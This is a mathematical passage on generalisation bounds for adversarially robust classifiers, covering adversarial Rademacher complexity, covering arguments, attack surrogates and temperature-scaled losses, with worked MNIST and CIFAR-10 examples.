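If the good classifier uses every pixel equally, the $\ell_1$ limit has to be 28 times larger, which cancels its advantage on the attack term and makes the clean term worse. If four pixels are enough, the $\ell_1$ limit is better on both terms.

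### The published upper and lower bounds

Khim and Loh limit the $\ell_2$ norm and the dual norm separately, so their attack term is εD/(2√n) with D as an assumption. They prove no lower bound. Yin and colleagues study $\ell_\infty$ attacks and prove both directions for weights with $\ell_r$ norm at most W:

$$\max\Big(\mathfrak R,\;c\,\varepsilon W\frac{d^{\,1-1/r}}{\sqrt n}\Big)\;\le\;\tilde{\mathfrak R}\;\le\;\mathfrak R+\varepsilon W\frac{d^{\,1-1/r}}{\sqrt n}.$$

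Here $\mathfrak R$ is the complexity without an attacker and c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. The upper bound lacks the factor 1/2 because the proof counts the attack's contribution for every pattern of coin flips, including those where setting w = 0 would remove it.

Awasthi and colleagues recover the factor 1/2, allow any attack norm, and show that

$$\max\Big(\mathfrak R,\;\frac{\varepsilon D}{2\sqrt{2n}}\Big)\;\le\;\tilde{\mathfrak R}\;\le\;\mathfrak R+\frac{\varepsilon D}{2\sqrt n}.$$

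The proof of the lower bound uses symmetry. Flipping every random sign and replacing $w$ by $-w$ reverses the sign of the attack term but leaves the data term unchanged. Both versions have the same expected supremum, so averaging them cancels the attack term and shows that $\tilde{\mathfrak R}$ is at least $\mathfrak R$. A similar average cancels the data term and leaves the attack term. Khintchine's inequality then gives the constant, because it implies that the expected value of $|\bar\sigma|$ is at least $1/\sqrt{2n}$.

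It follows that the upper bound is never more than 1 + √2, or about 2.4, times the true complexity. (Yin and colleagues' proof treats an upper bound as an equality at one step and so overstates the attack term in the lower bound by a factor of two. Their theorem still holds, because c can be smaller.)

A lower bound that takes the maximum of the clean complexity and an attack term is weak when the clean complexity is the larger of the two. In the MNIST-sized example, the attack term is 0.0040W, while the clean complexity is at least 0.029W for images of length 10. The lower bound therefore doesn't show whether the attack adds any complexity.

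With K classes, the attacker's best perturbation depends on which rival class it targets. Yin and colleagues calculate this choice exactly for the training term. Targeting rival j lowers the margin by ε‖w_y − w_j‖₁, and the attacker picks the rival with the lowest resulting margin. Khim and Loh instead lower the correct score and raise every rival score by its own worst amount. This is simpler but pessimistic, because one perturbation usually can't do all of these at once. For example, a pixel with the same weight in two classes cannot change the margin between them, but their method counts it twice. However, their complexity term grows in proportion to K, more slowly than the attack term of Yin and colleagues, which grows as $K^{3/2}$.

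### Experiments on MNIST

Yin and colleagues tested two predictions with ten-class linear classifiers, using cross-entropy and the exact attack. They trained on only 1,000 images to make the gap easier to see. They repeated each setting ten times, drawing a new random sample each time.

In the first experiment they added a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights and varied both its strength and ε. The robust gap shrank as the penalty grew. They found the same with a four-layer network trained and tested with PGD on all of MNIST. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for $\ell_1$ in particular, since they did not compare it with an $\ell_2$ penalty. Any strong enough penalty removes the gap by driving the weights to zero, which also destroys the classifier's accuracy.

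The second experiment varied the dimension with no penalty. The researchers shrank the images to 196 pixels by merging each 2 × 2 patch into one pixel, and enlarged them to 3,136 pixels by replacing each pixel of value a with four of value a/2. Both changes keep the length of every image the same. The bound therefore predicts a constant clean term and an attack term that doubles from 196 to 784 pixels and again from 784 to 3,136. The measured gap increased with dimension.

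But enlarging the images also makes the attack stronger, because each pixel is half as bright and the attacker can still change it by ε. A linear classifier gains nothing by giving different weights to four identical pixels, so attacking the enlarged images with ε is equivalent to attacking the originals with 2ε. The comparison between 784 and 3,136 pixels therefore tests attack strength. It supports the product ε√d in the bound but doesn't show a separate effect of dimension.

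### What the lower bounds do and do not prove

For linear classifiers with an $\ell_2$ limit on the weights and an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$. This is a lower bound on the complexity of the class, so it does not imply that robust generalisation must get harder as the dimension grows.

For a given w, the attacker subtracts the same ε‖w‖₁ from every margin, on training images and new images alike, so the gap between the average margins on the two sets does not change. Rademacher complexity still increases, because the random signs in its definition rarely balance exactly and a constant shift correlates slightly with them. Complexity tracks the largest gap in a class only up to an error as large as this increase.

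The attack can affect the gap in a bounded loss such as the ramp, but we can avoid the √d there too. The worst-case losses depend on the clean margins and one extra number, ε‖w‖₁. To cover the losses to within ζ, we can cover the clean margins to within γζ/2 and approximate ε‖w‖₁ with a grid of about $\varepsilon W\sqrt d/(\gamma\zeta)$ values. The grid adds the logarithm of its size to log N, so the dimension now appears inside a logarithm. In the MNIST-sized example with W/γ = 10 and ζ = 0.01, the grid has 2,800 values and adds about 8. This fits with a result by Cullina and colleagues, cited by Yin and colleagues, that an attacker does not increase linear classifiers' VC dimension, a measure of complexity based on the error count.

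The lower bounds also don't determine which classifier training will return. The attack term is largest for classifiers that spread their weight evenly over all inputs, and training won't necessarily return one of these.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the worst-case logistic loss under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, with data that some linear classifier separates robustly. At any constant step size, the direction of the weights converges to the one that maximises the robust margin relative to the $\ell_2$ norm. The robust margin subtracts ε‖w‖₁, so training discourages a large $\ell_1$ norm but does not minimise it. Convergence is very slow, with an error of order log log t / log t after t steps.

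Changing the training algorithm can greatly change the robust gap. Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time and favours a small $\ell_1$ norm. They used synthetic data that a linear classifier could fit perfectly even under attack. When both the true weights and the inputs were dense, the two algorithms generalised about equally well without an attacker. With an attacker and few training examples, their robust gaps differed by more than 20 percentage points, although the bounds had predicted roughly equal performance.

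*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) combines complexity bounds with an exact calculation of the robust error of trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data, in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, an $\ell_1$ penalty beats an $\ell_2$ penalty when ε is large and data are scarce. With as many examples as dimensions, the penalty norm that gives the lowest robust error moves smoothly from $\ell_2$ towards $\ell_1$ as ε grows.

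## How is the maximum over perturbations handled in a deep network?

A formula gives the worst perturbation of any input to a linear classifier, but there is no such formula for deep networks. Awasthi and colleagues point out that even checking whether a given network withstands every perturbation of a given input is NP-hard. A proof therefore has to bound the complexity of the worst-case losses without knowing the worst perturbations.

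### Why the proofs without an attacker break down

The covering argument compares a network f with a nearby network $\hat f$ from the cover, on the same inputs. Under attack, each network has its own worst point in the perturbation set, and the two points can be far apart even when the networks are almost identical. For example, if the scores are 0.01x and −0.01x, with x = 0, ε = 1 and a positive label, the attacker moves the input to −1 against the first score and to +1 against the second.

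We could try to bridge the two worst points, $x_f$ and $x_{\hat f}$, with the triangle inequality:

$$|f(x_f)-\hat f(x_{\hat f})|\;\le\;|f(x_f)-\hat f(x_f)|+|\hat f(x_f)-\hat f(x_{\hat f})|.$$

A finer cover shrinks the first term on the right, but the second term can be as large as 2ε times the Lipschitz constant of $\hat f$ with respect to its input, however fine the cover is, so this approach does not give a useful bound.

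A further problem is that layer-by-layer proofs, such as that of Bartlett and colleagues, need the first layer's inputs to stay fixed. An attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the whole network, so changing the last layer can change the worst-case perturbation and therefore the first layer's inputs.

Peeling, the main alternative to covering, fails for a similar reason. It removes the last layer and bounds the complexity of l-layer networks by a multiple of the complexity of (l − 1)-layer networks. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir used it to prove a bound for the setting without an attacker that grows only as √l and does not depend on the width. Xiao and colleagues show that, with an attacker, removing the last layer leaves an (l − 1)-layer network evaluated at points chosen to attack the l-layer network. This is not the adversarial complexity of the smaller network, so the induction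 stops after one step.

### Attack surrogates

Early work avoided the maximum by replacing the worst-case loss with something easier to analyse. Suppose such an attack surrogate is never smaller than the worst-case loss, and write $\hat R$ and $\hat R_n$ for its risk on the distribution and on the sample. The generalisation theorem applies to the surrogate, so

$$\tilde R(f)\;\le\;\hat R(f)\;\le\;\hat R_n(f)+\text{complexity and confidence terms}.$$

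This is a valid bound on the robust risk. For the robust gap, however, it gives only

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\;\le\;\big[\hat R_n(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\big]+\text{complexity and confidence terms}.$$

The bracketed term measures how much the surrogate overestimates the attack's effect on the training data, and it does not shrink with more data. If the surrogate's training risk is 0.60 and the true robust training risk is 0.05, the bound on the gap is above 0.55 for any n.

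The tree transform of Khim and Loh is a surrogate of this kind for networks of any depth with increasing activations. It lets the attacker pick a different perturbation for each path from a first-layer unit to the output. This can only help the attacker, since the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. Each first-layer unit is linear before its activation, so the formula from the linear case applies, and the attack shifts the pre-activation of a unit with weight vector $a$ up or down by $\varepsilon\|a\|_q$. The direction depends on the label and on the signs of the later weights along the path.

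The exaggeration can be severe. Suppose two hidden units both compute ρ(x), and the output is the first minus the second. The score is zero for every input, so no attack can change it. With x = 1, ε = 0.1 and a positive label, the tree transform feeds 0.9 to the first unit and 1.1 to the second, which gives a score of −0.2.

In return, the complexity bound is simple. If no training input is longer than B, the transformed scores have complexity at most

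$$A\,\big(B\,\|W_1\|_F+\varepsilon a_q\big)\,\frac{\sqrt{2(l-1)\log2}+1}{\sqrt n},$$

where $a_q$ is the largest $\ell_q$ norm of any first-layer unit's weights. A is a product over the later layers, in which each layer contributes the largest $\ell_1$ norm of any row of its weight matrix. The width does not appear explicitly.

The transform can be computed with only a few times the work of an ordinary evaluation. The perturbation on a path depends only on the first-layer unit and a sign, so it is enough to carry a lower and an upper limit on each unit's output from layer to layer. Khim and Loh consider the transform impractical to compute for large networks because the number of paths is the product of the hidden widths, or a billion for three hidden layers of 1,000 units, but this method does not process each path separately.

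Yin and colleagues treat ReLU networks with one hidden layer under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, using a relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues. The attack can change the difference between two class scores by at most ε times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of that difference's gradient. The gradient depends on which hidden units are active, and finding the worst combination is a hard combinatorial problem. The relaxation replaces the on/off choices with a positive semidefinite matrix, which turns the problem into a semidefinite program that can be solved efficiently. The solution gives an upper bound on how much the attack can change the score difference.

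Yin and colleagues subtract this limit from the margin before applying the ramp loss. The limit depends on the weights and ε but not on the image, so the attack again acts as a constant shift, as it did for linear classifiers. They can therefore use the bound of Bartlett and colleagues for the unperturbed images and add only $2\varepsilon b_1b_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ to the bound on the error, where $b_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all first-layer weights and $b_2$ is the sum over classes of the Euclidean norm of the class's output weights. The training term is again larger, because every image's margin is reduced by the amount computed for the most vulnerable class.

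Gao and Wang (2021), in *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, replace the maximum with the loss after a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. This attack moves each coordinate by ε in the direction that initially increases the loss. The resulting loss can underestimate the worst-case loss but never exceeds it. A generalisation bound for this surrogate therefore limits the gap between training and test loss only under this attack. A stronger attack may still succeed on both training and test images, or mostly on test images.

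Their proof also assumes that the gradient of the loss has size at least κ at every input, and the bound grows without limit as κ approaches zero. Xiao and colleagues criticise this assumption. Good classifiers violate it most clearly, because the ramp loss has zero gradient wherever the margin exceeds γ, and the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks along with the loss.

For networks with one hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues bounded the adversarial complexity itself, with no surrogate. They had warned that bounds on surrogates may not give meaningful guarantees for the original loss. With $h_1$ hidden units and weight matrices of norm at most $M_1$ and $M_2$, their bound is proportional to

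$$(B+\varepsilon)\,M_1M_2\,\sqrt{\frac{h_1d\,\log n}{n}}.$$

### Comparing two networks at one input

Xiao and colleagues bound the complexity of the worst-case losses directly for networks of any depth. Their proof appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in June 2026. The proof relies on a short lemma, which holds for any loss continuous in the input and any closed and bounded perturbation set.

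**Lemma.** For any two networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ and any example (x, y), some point $\bar x$ in B(x) satisfies

$$\Big|\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell(f_1(x'),y)-\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell(f_2(x'),y)\Big|\;\le\;\big|\ell(f_1(\bar x),y)-\ell(f_2(\bar x),y)\big|.$$

**Proof.** Write $g_1(x')$ and $g_2(x')$ for the two losses at $x'$. Both are continuous, so they reach their maxima at some points $x_1$ and $x_2$ of B(x). Suppose first that $g_1(x_1)\ge g_2(x_2)$. Since $x_2$ maximises $g_2$, we have $g_2(x_2)\ge g_2(x_1)$, and hence

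$$0\;\le\;g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\;\le\;g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_1).$$

So $\bar x=x_1$ satisfies the lemma. If instead $g_1(x_1)<g_2(x_2)$, the same argument with the networks exchanged gives $\bar x=x_2$. ∎

Xiao and colleagues call $\bar x$ an intermediate adversarial example. It is the worst point of whichever network has the larger worst-case loss; the other network's worst point may not give a valid bound. Suppose the scores are 0.2x and −0.1x, the label is positive, x = 1 and ε = 0.5. The attacker can reduce the first margin to 0.1, at the point 0.5, and the second to −0.15, at the point 1.5, so the worst margins differ by 0.25. The second network has the larger worst-case loss. At its worst point, 1.5, the two margins are 0.3 and −0.15, and their difference of 0.45 is a valid upper bound on 0.25. At 0.5 the margins differ by only 0.15, which is too small to be one.

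The proof works without computing $\bar x$, because it requires only that such a point exists and lies in the perturbation set. For the single-weight classifier, the worst-case margins of two weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ therefore differ by at most $|w_1-w_2|(B+\varepsilon)$, so a grid of M(B + ε)/ζ weights is enough. With M = 2, B = 3 and ζ = 0.5 as before, an attack of radius 0.5 raises the number of grid points from 12 to 14.

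The lemma also explains why the maximum leaves the loss's Lipschitz constant unchanged. Its right-hand side contains two ordinary losses at a common input. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the logits, then

$$\big|\ell(f_1(\bar x),y)-\ell(f_2(\bar x),y)\big|\;\le\;L\,\|f_1(\bar x)-f_2(\bar x)\|_2 .$$

Everything calculated earlier about ramp losses, temperatures and offsets therefore carries over to worst-case losses without an extra factor.

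With two classes, we could have avoided the lemma at this step, because the worst-case loss is the loss at the smallest margin in the perturbation set. This argument fails for the soft margin loss with more than two classes, because that loss depends on every logit, so the point with the largest loss need not be the point with the smallest margin.

### Covering the weights

We now have two networks at a common input, but the input depends on both of them, including their last layers. An output cover, such as the one that Bartlett and colleagues build with Maurey's lemma, guarantees closeness only at the n training inputs and says nothing about $\bar x$. A cover of the weights guarantees closeness at every input up to a given length, so it does not matter which one $\bar x$ is. (Other proofs keep output covers by adding points from the perturbation sets to the sample, or by requiring covers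 that hold for all inputs at once.)

The length of $\bar x$ is easy to bound. If the training inputs have $\ell_p$ norm at most B and the attack has $\ell_p$ radius ε, then $\bar x$ has $\ell_p$ norm at most B + ε. Its Euclidean length is therefore at most

$$B_\varepsilon=\max\big\{1,\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}\big\}\,(B+\varepsilon).$$

Let $M_j$ be an upper limit on the Frobenius norm of $W_j$, and suppose for now that the activations are ReLUs. Replacing the layers one at a time, exactly as without an attacker, changes the logits at $\bar x$ by at most

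$$B_\varepsilon\prod_{k=1}^{l}M_k\;\sum_{j=1}^{l}\frac{\eta_j}{M_j},$$

where $\eta_j$ is the precision of the cover in layer j. Write |W| for the number of weights in the network. The worst-case losses then have a cover with

$$\log N(\zeta)\;\le\;|W|\,\log\frac{3\,l\,L\,B_\varepsilon\prod_jM_j}{\zeta}.$$

The only change from the earlier weight cover, apart from the choice of matrix norm, is that $B_\varepsilon$ replaces B.

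For the earlier two-layer network with 1,002,000 weights and inputs of length at most 1, the weight cover had a log size of 5.1 million at a loss precision of 0.1. An $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.1 adds 1,002,000 × log 1.1, or about 96,000, which is less than 2% of that. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of the same radius can move an input with 1,000 coordinates a distance of 3.2, which adds 1.4 million. The output cover had a log size of only 371,000, so losing it increases the log size far more than the $\ell_2$ attack does.

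### The theorem for K classes

The last step is Dudley's integral, which needs to know how far apart the loss patterns can be. Compare any network in the class with the network whose weights are all zero. By the lemma, their worst-case losses differ by at most $L B_\varepsilon\prod_jM_j$ on every example. Integrating over this range gives

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\;\le\;6\,L\,B_\varepsilon\prod_{j=1}^{l}M_j\,\sqrt{\frac{|W|\,(1+\log6l)}{n}}.$$

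Xiao and colleagues instead assume that some network in the class has zero worst-case loss on every example, which the comparison with the zero network makes unnecessary. They also use the looser margin constant of 2, and their theorem has a larger constant. For networks with at least two layers, activations that are $L_\rho$-Lipschitz and map 0 to 0, and a ramp loss of width γ, it is

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\;\le\;\frac{48}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\max\big\{1,d^{\,1/2-1/p}\big\}\,(B+\varepsilon)\,L_\rho^{\,l-1}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{l}h_jh_{j-1}\,\log(3l)}\;\prod_{j=1}^{l}M_j .$$

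Here $h_j$ is the width of layer j, with $h_0=d$ and $h_l=K$, so the sum under the root is |W|. The table gives the size of each factor for a ten-layer ReLU network with hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and the attack is bounded in $\ell_\infty$ by ε = 8/255.

| Factor | Where it comes from | Size |
|---|---|---|
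| 48/γ | 24 from Dudley's integral, times the ramp loss's Lipschitz constant of 2/γ | 48/γ |
| 1/√n | Random signs partly cancel over n examples | 1/224 |
| $\max\{1,d^{1/2-1/p}\}$ | Conversion from the attack's norm to Euclidean length | 55.4 |
| B + ε | Largest perturbed input, in the attack's norm | 1.03 |
| $L_\rho^{l-1}$ | Stretching by the activations | 1 |
| $\sqrt{\sum h_jh_{j-1}\log(3l)}$ | Size of the weight cover | 6,100 |
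| $\prod M_j$ | Stretching by the layers | $\prod M_j$ |

Their product is about $75{,}000\prod_jM_j/\gamma$. With the sharper margin constant of √2, the bound derived from the zero network is 4.6 times smaller for this network, but still very large.

The attack radius ε has little direct effect on the bound. Setting it to zero lowers the bound by only 3%, because the perturbation is small compared with the images. Measuring the images by their Euclidean length gives a slightly sharper bound, in which $B_\varepsilon$ is that length plus $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. An image with every colour value at 0.5 has length 27.7, and the attack adds at most 1.7, or 6%. So if this bound is to explain a robust gap several times larger than the ordinary one, nearly all of the increase must come from smaller margins and larger weights in adversarially trained networks, which is what Xiao and colleagues measured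 in their experiments.

No choice of γ makes the published bound useful for a network of realistic size. As before, γ has to stay below the largest possible margin, which here is $\sqrt2\,B_\varepsilon\prod_jM_j$. For any such γ, the theorem's bound on the complexity of a ReLU network is at least $34\sqrt{|W|\log(3l)/n}$. With 50,000 examples, this is below 1/2 only if |W| log(3l) is below 10.9, so a two-layer network could have at most six weights.

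Because the ramp loss never exceeds 1, we can do better by stopping the integral at 1/2, as in the case without an attacker. The result is

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\;\le\;6\sqrt{\frac{|W|\,\big(1+\log(6\,l\,L\,B_\varepsilon\prod_jM_j)\big)}{n}}.$$

In this version of the bound, the norms, the margin and the attack radius all appear inside the logarithm. For any γ below the largest possible margin, $L\,B_\varepsilon\prod_jM_j$ is at least 1. With 50,000 examples, the bound for a two-layer network is then below 1/2 only if the network has at most 99 weights, so this version is still vacuous in practice.

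Xiao and colleagues also prove a two-class version in which $M_j$ bounds the largest $\ell_1$ norm of any row of $W_j$ instead of the Frobenius norm. The proof tracks the largest coordinate of each layer's output. An input's largest coordinate is at most its $\ell_p$ norm, so the factor $d^{1/2-1/p}$ disappears for every attack. The same argument works for K classes if we use the loss's $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant.

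For one hidden layer, their Frobenius bound improves on that of Awasthi and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$, ignoring constants. They also construct an activation and a dataset for which the complexity of the worst-case scores is at least proportional to $(B+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$. So for these norms, only the dependence on depth and width could still improve in general.

### Using a temperature-scaled loss

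The proof works for any loss that is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm of the logits, not only the ramp loss, if we replace 48/γ in the theorem with 24L. The soft margin loss $S_{m,T}$ has L = √2/T, so the factor becomes 34/T. Halving the temperature doubles the complexity bound, as halving γ does for the ramp loss.

The generalisation theorem also requires a bounded loss, and here the soft margin loss needs more care. The norm limits do bound the logits, even under attack. The logit vector is never longer than $R=B_\varepsilon\prod_jM_j$, so two logits differ by at most √2R, and

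$$S_{m,T}\;\le\;\log K+\frac{\sqrt2\,R+m}{T}.$$

But this also puts the product of norms into the confidence term. With R = 1,000, T = 1, m = 0 and ten classes, the loss can reach 1,417. On 50,000 examples at 95% confidence, the confidence term is then 26, compared with 0.018 for the ramp loss.

The cap introduced earlier, which divides the loss by $c=\log(1+e^{m/T})$ and cuts it off at 1, solves this. The cap preserves order, so capping the worst-case loss gives the same number as taking the worst case of the capped loss. A network can therefore train on the ordinary soft margin loss, and the cap enters only when we evaluate the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ReLU network in the class has

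$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\Big\{1,\;\frac1c\max_{x'\in B(x_i)}S_{m,T}(f(x'),y_i)\Big\}+\frac{68\,R}{Tc}\sqrt{\frac{|W|\log(3l)}{n}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The 68 is twice 34, because the generalisation theorem doubles the complexity. The table compares the possible substitutions.

| Loss | Factor in place of 48/γ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, with the sharper margin constant | 34/γ | 1 |
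| Soft margin | 34/T | log K + (√2R + m)/T |
| Soft margin times T | 34 | T log K + √2R + m |
| Soft margin divided by c, capped at 1 | 34/(Tc) | 1 |
| Twice the sigmoid, capped at 1 | 17/T | 1 |

For plain cross-entropy, the capped factor is 49/T. With a positive offset, it tends to 34/m as the temperature falls.

Capping also matters for the logarithmic version of the bound, which grows in proportion to the loss's maximum value C. For the uncapped soft margin loss, C is roughly proportional to R/T, so the product of norms reappears outside the logarithm.

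### Other architectures

The argument requires only that the network's weights lie in a bounded set and that a small change in them has a small effect on the output at every input up to a given length, so Xiao and colleagues extend their bounds to convolutional networks. In 2025, researchers also applied adversarial Rademacher complexity to unfolding networks, whose layers copy the steps of an iterative algorithm for reconstructing a signal from incomplete measurements.

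If such a network uses the same square matrix in every layer, the cover has to approximate that matrix only once. An error in the matrix still enters at every layer, so the expression inside the logarithm stays the same. However, the number of weights in front of the logarithm falls by a factor of l. For ten layers of width 1,000, the number of weights falls from ten million to one million, which makes the complexity bound about three times smaller.

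## Can the dependence on width and input dimension be removed?

The weight cover holds at every input, so it works under attack, but the logarithm of its size grows linearly with the number of weights. Without an attacker, output covers avoid this growth, and the width and input dimension appear only in a logarithm and in the norms. Two lines of work try to recover these smaller covers for worst-case losses.

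### Adding perturbed inputs to the training set

Output covers are accurate only at the inputs in the sample, so Mustafa and colleagues add perturbed copies of each training input and cover the outputs on this larger sample.

Suppose moving the perturbation a distance t changes the loss by at most Gt, for every network in the class. Choose a finite grid of perturbations such that every allowed perturbation is within ζ/(2G) of a grid point, and add a copy of each training input for every grid point. Take a cover that matches the losses to within ζ/2 at every point of this larger sample. At any other perturbation, the network's loss differs by at most ζ/2 from its loss at the nearest grid point, where the cover is accurate to ζ/2. So the cover matches the losses to within ζ over the whole perturbation set. Two functions that never differ by more than ζ have maxima within ζ of each other, so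 this is also a ζ-cover of the worst-case losses.

The size of the grid grows exponentially with d, but the proof still works because the size of an output cover depends only on the logarithm of the number of points.

A linear classifier whose weights have $\ell_1$ norm at most W shows why. Maurey's lemma approximates its weight vector by the mean of k random draws, each with a single non-zero weight of size W. At any one input, the k drawn scores are independent and no larger than r, which is W times the input's largest coordinate. By Hoeffding's inequality, their mean misses the true score by more than ζ with probability at most $2e^{-k\zeta^2/(2r^2)}$. For some list of draws to succeed at all N points, it is enough that N times this probability is below 1:

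$$k>\frac{2r^2}{\zeta^2}\log(2N).$$

Multiplying the number of points by $A^d$ adds only $d\log A$ to its logarithm. The log of the cover's size then grows in proportion to $d$, and the complexity bound, which contains the square root of that log, grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

For MNIST with ε = 0.1, a grid that fixes each pixel to within 0.001 has 100 values per pixel, which gives $10^{1568}$ perturbed copies of every image. This raises log(2N) from 11.7 to 3,622, so the complexity bound becomes about 18 times larger.

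The number of classes enters in the same way. As in Lei and colleagues' proof for the setting without attacks, each pair of an input and a class counts as one point, so ten classes add log 10 = 2.3 to the 3,622.

For deep networks, Mustafa and colleagues combine this grid with an output cover from earlier work by Ledent and colleagues. In the notation used so far, with spectral norms at most $s_j$ and $P=\prod_js_j$, their bound on the robust gap for the ramp loss is proportional to

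$$\frac{l\,B_\varepsilon P}{\gamma\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{l}\frac{b_j^2}{s_j^2}}\;\sqrt{d\,\log(\cdots)}\;\log n .$$

The omitted logarithm contains the width, the norms, n, ε and 1/γ. Outside it, the width enters only through $b_j$, the sum of the Euclidean norms of the units' incoming weights. The paper assumes a bound on the Frobenius norm, which is smaller than $b_j$, but the cover requires a bound on $b_j$ itself for every layer except the last. As in the attack-free case, $b_j/s_j$ can be as large as h.

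Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the bound depends on the dimension both through the grid and through $B_\varepsilon$, which includes the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which can be $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. The exact formula for linear classifiers avoids the grid factor, and Mustafa and colleagues recommend bounds based on this formula when $K$ is below $\sqrt d$.

The grid can make the new bound's cover larger than the weight cover. For the earlier two-layer network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the weight cover had a log size of 5.2 million under an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.1. At the same precision, the new bound's cover has a log size of about 44 million, even if we set the bound's unspecified constants to 1. Without the grid, the log size for 50,000 training examples would be about 330,000, so the grid makes it about 130 times larger.

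### Attacks with few parameters

This argument depends on the number of parameters the attacker controls. If a network first projected its inputs onto a fixed set of d′ directions, a grid in d′ dimensions would be enough. Mustafa and colleagues conjecture that a similar improvement is possible when the network learns its own dimension reduction.

The argument also applies to attacks that transform an input instead of adding noise to it, provided the loss is Lipschitz in the attack's parameters. The main example is rotating or shearing an image. A 2 × 2 matrix maps each pixel's position to a position in the original image, and interpolation between neighbouring pixels gives the new brightness. Even a small rotation can change a pixel from black to white, so an $\ell_\infty$ ball that contained such rotations would contain almost every image.

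The attacker controls only four numbers, so a grid with a million values for each adds 4 × log(1,000,000) = 55 to log(2N), compared with 3,610 for the noise attack. The image size now appears only inside the logarithm, because it affects how fast the loss changes with the matrix.

The proof assumes that a transformation at most quadruples the Euclidean length of an image. This is reasonable for rotations, but the perturbation set includes every matrix with entries up to a fixed limit, and some of these matrices magnify the image. Magnifying a single bright pixel tenfold spreads it over hundreds of pixels and increases the image's Euclidean length more than sixfold. To repair the bound, we can replace four times the original length with the greatest length any allowed transformation produces.

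### Faster rates when the training loss is low

None of the bounds so far shrinks faster than 1/√n. For smooth losses, Mustafa and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks almost as fast as 1/n when the robust training loss is zero.

A function is H-smooth if its slope changes by at most H per unit of distance. If a smooth function g is never negative, its slope is at most $\sqrt{2Hg}$. This is because moving a distance |g′|/H downhill lowers g by at least g′²/(2H), and g cannot fall below zero. So the loss is nearly flat wherever it is nearly zero. For two logit vectors a and b, this leads to a condition of the form

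$$|\ell(a,y)-\ell(b,y)|\;\le\;\lambda\,\sqrt{\max\{\ell(a,y),\,\ell(b,y)\}}\;\|a-b\|_\infty .$$

The same condition holds for worst-case losses if we replace the distance on the right by its maximum over the perturbation set.

Now consider only networks whose robust training loss is at most r. Suppose that we cover their logits to within η, using members of the same group. The root-mean-square error in the losses is then at most $\lambda\eta\sqrt{2r}$, so the complexity of this group shrinks in proportion to √r. If we write it as $\lambda Q\sqrt{r/n}$, where Q measures the complexity of the logits, it equals r at $r^*=\lambda^2Q^2/n$. The theorem then has the form

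$$\tilde R(f)\;\le\;\tilde R_n(f)+106\,r^*+\sqrt{8\,r^*\,\tilde R_n(f)}+\text{smaller terms}.$$

If the training loss is zero, only $r^*$ and the smaller terms remain, and these shrink as 1/n up to logarithms.

However, $r^*$ is the square of λQ/√n, and λQ/√n is roughly what the ordinary bound would give. Squaring helps only when that number is below 1. Ignoring constants, 0.1 becomes 0.01, but 10 becomes 100. The constants in the theorem make this worse. The paper uses λ = 4√6/γ. With γ = 1 and n = 50,000, the second term is then at least 104, even if the network contributes nothing to Q.

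The ramp loss does not satisfy the condition for any λ, because it has a corner at margin γ. Just below γ, the loss is almost zero but its slope still has size 1/γ. Mustafa and colleagues instead use a cubic curve that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over the same range. At a margin of 0.9γ, the cubic loss is 0.028 and its slope has size 0.54/γ, compared with 0.1 and 1/γ for the ramp.

Cross-entropy with temperature is smooth. If p is the vector of softmax probabilities at temperature T, the matrix of second derivatives in the logits is

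$$\frac{1}{T^2}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big).$$

For a change v in the logits, $v^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)v$ is the variance of the entries of v under the probabilities p. This variance is at most 1 if no logit changes by more than 1, so the smoothness constant is $1/T^2$ in $\ell_\infty$, and λ = √2/T satisfies the condition. The same holds with an offset m, which only changes p.

The theorem also requires a bounded loss. Capping the soft margin loss at $c=\log(1+e^{m/T})$ and dividing by $c$ preserves the condition, with $\lambda^2=2/(T^2c)$. For $m=1$, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raises $\lambda^2$ from 1.5 to 20, which multiplies $r^*$ in the fast-rate bound by about 13. This happens because the capped loss approaches the ramp, which has a corner. The effective Lipschitz constant in the ordinary bound rises only from 1.52 to 2.00, so a low temperature loosens that bound only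 a little.

### The uniform cover

In a 2024 conference paper, Xiao and colleagues stated a bound without the extra factor of √d from the grid. Let $\tilde B$ be the greatest Euclidean length of any perturbed training input, and let $a_j$ limit the sum of the absolute values of all weights in layer j. For a loss between 0 and 1 that is L-Lipschitz in $\ell_2$, their theorem bounds the robust gap by

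$$\tilde O\left(\frac{L\tilde BP}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{l}\Big(\frac{a_j}{s_j}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

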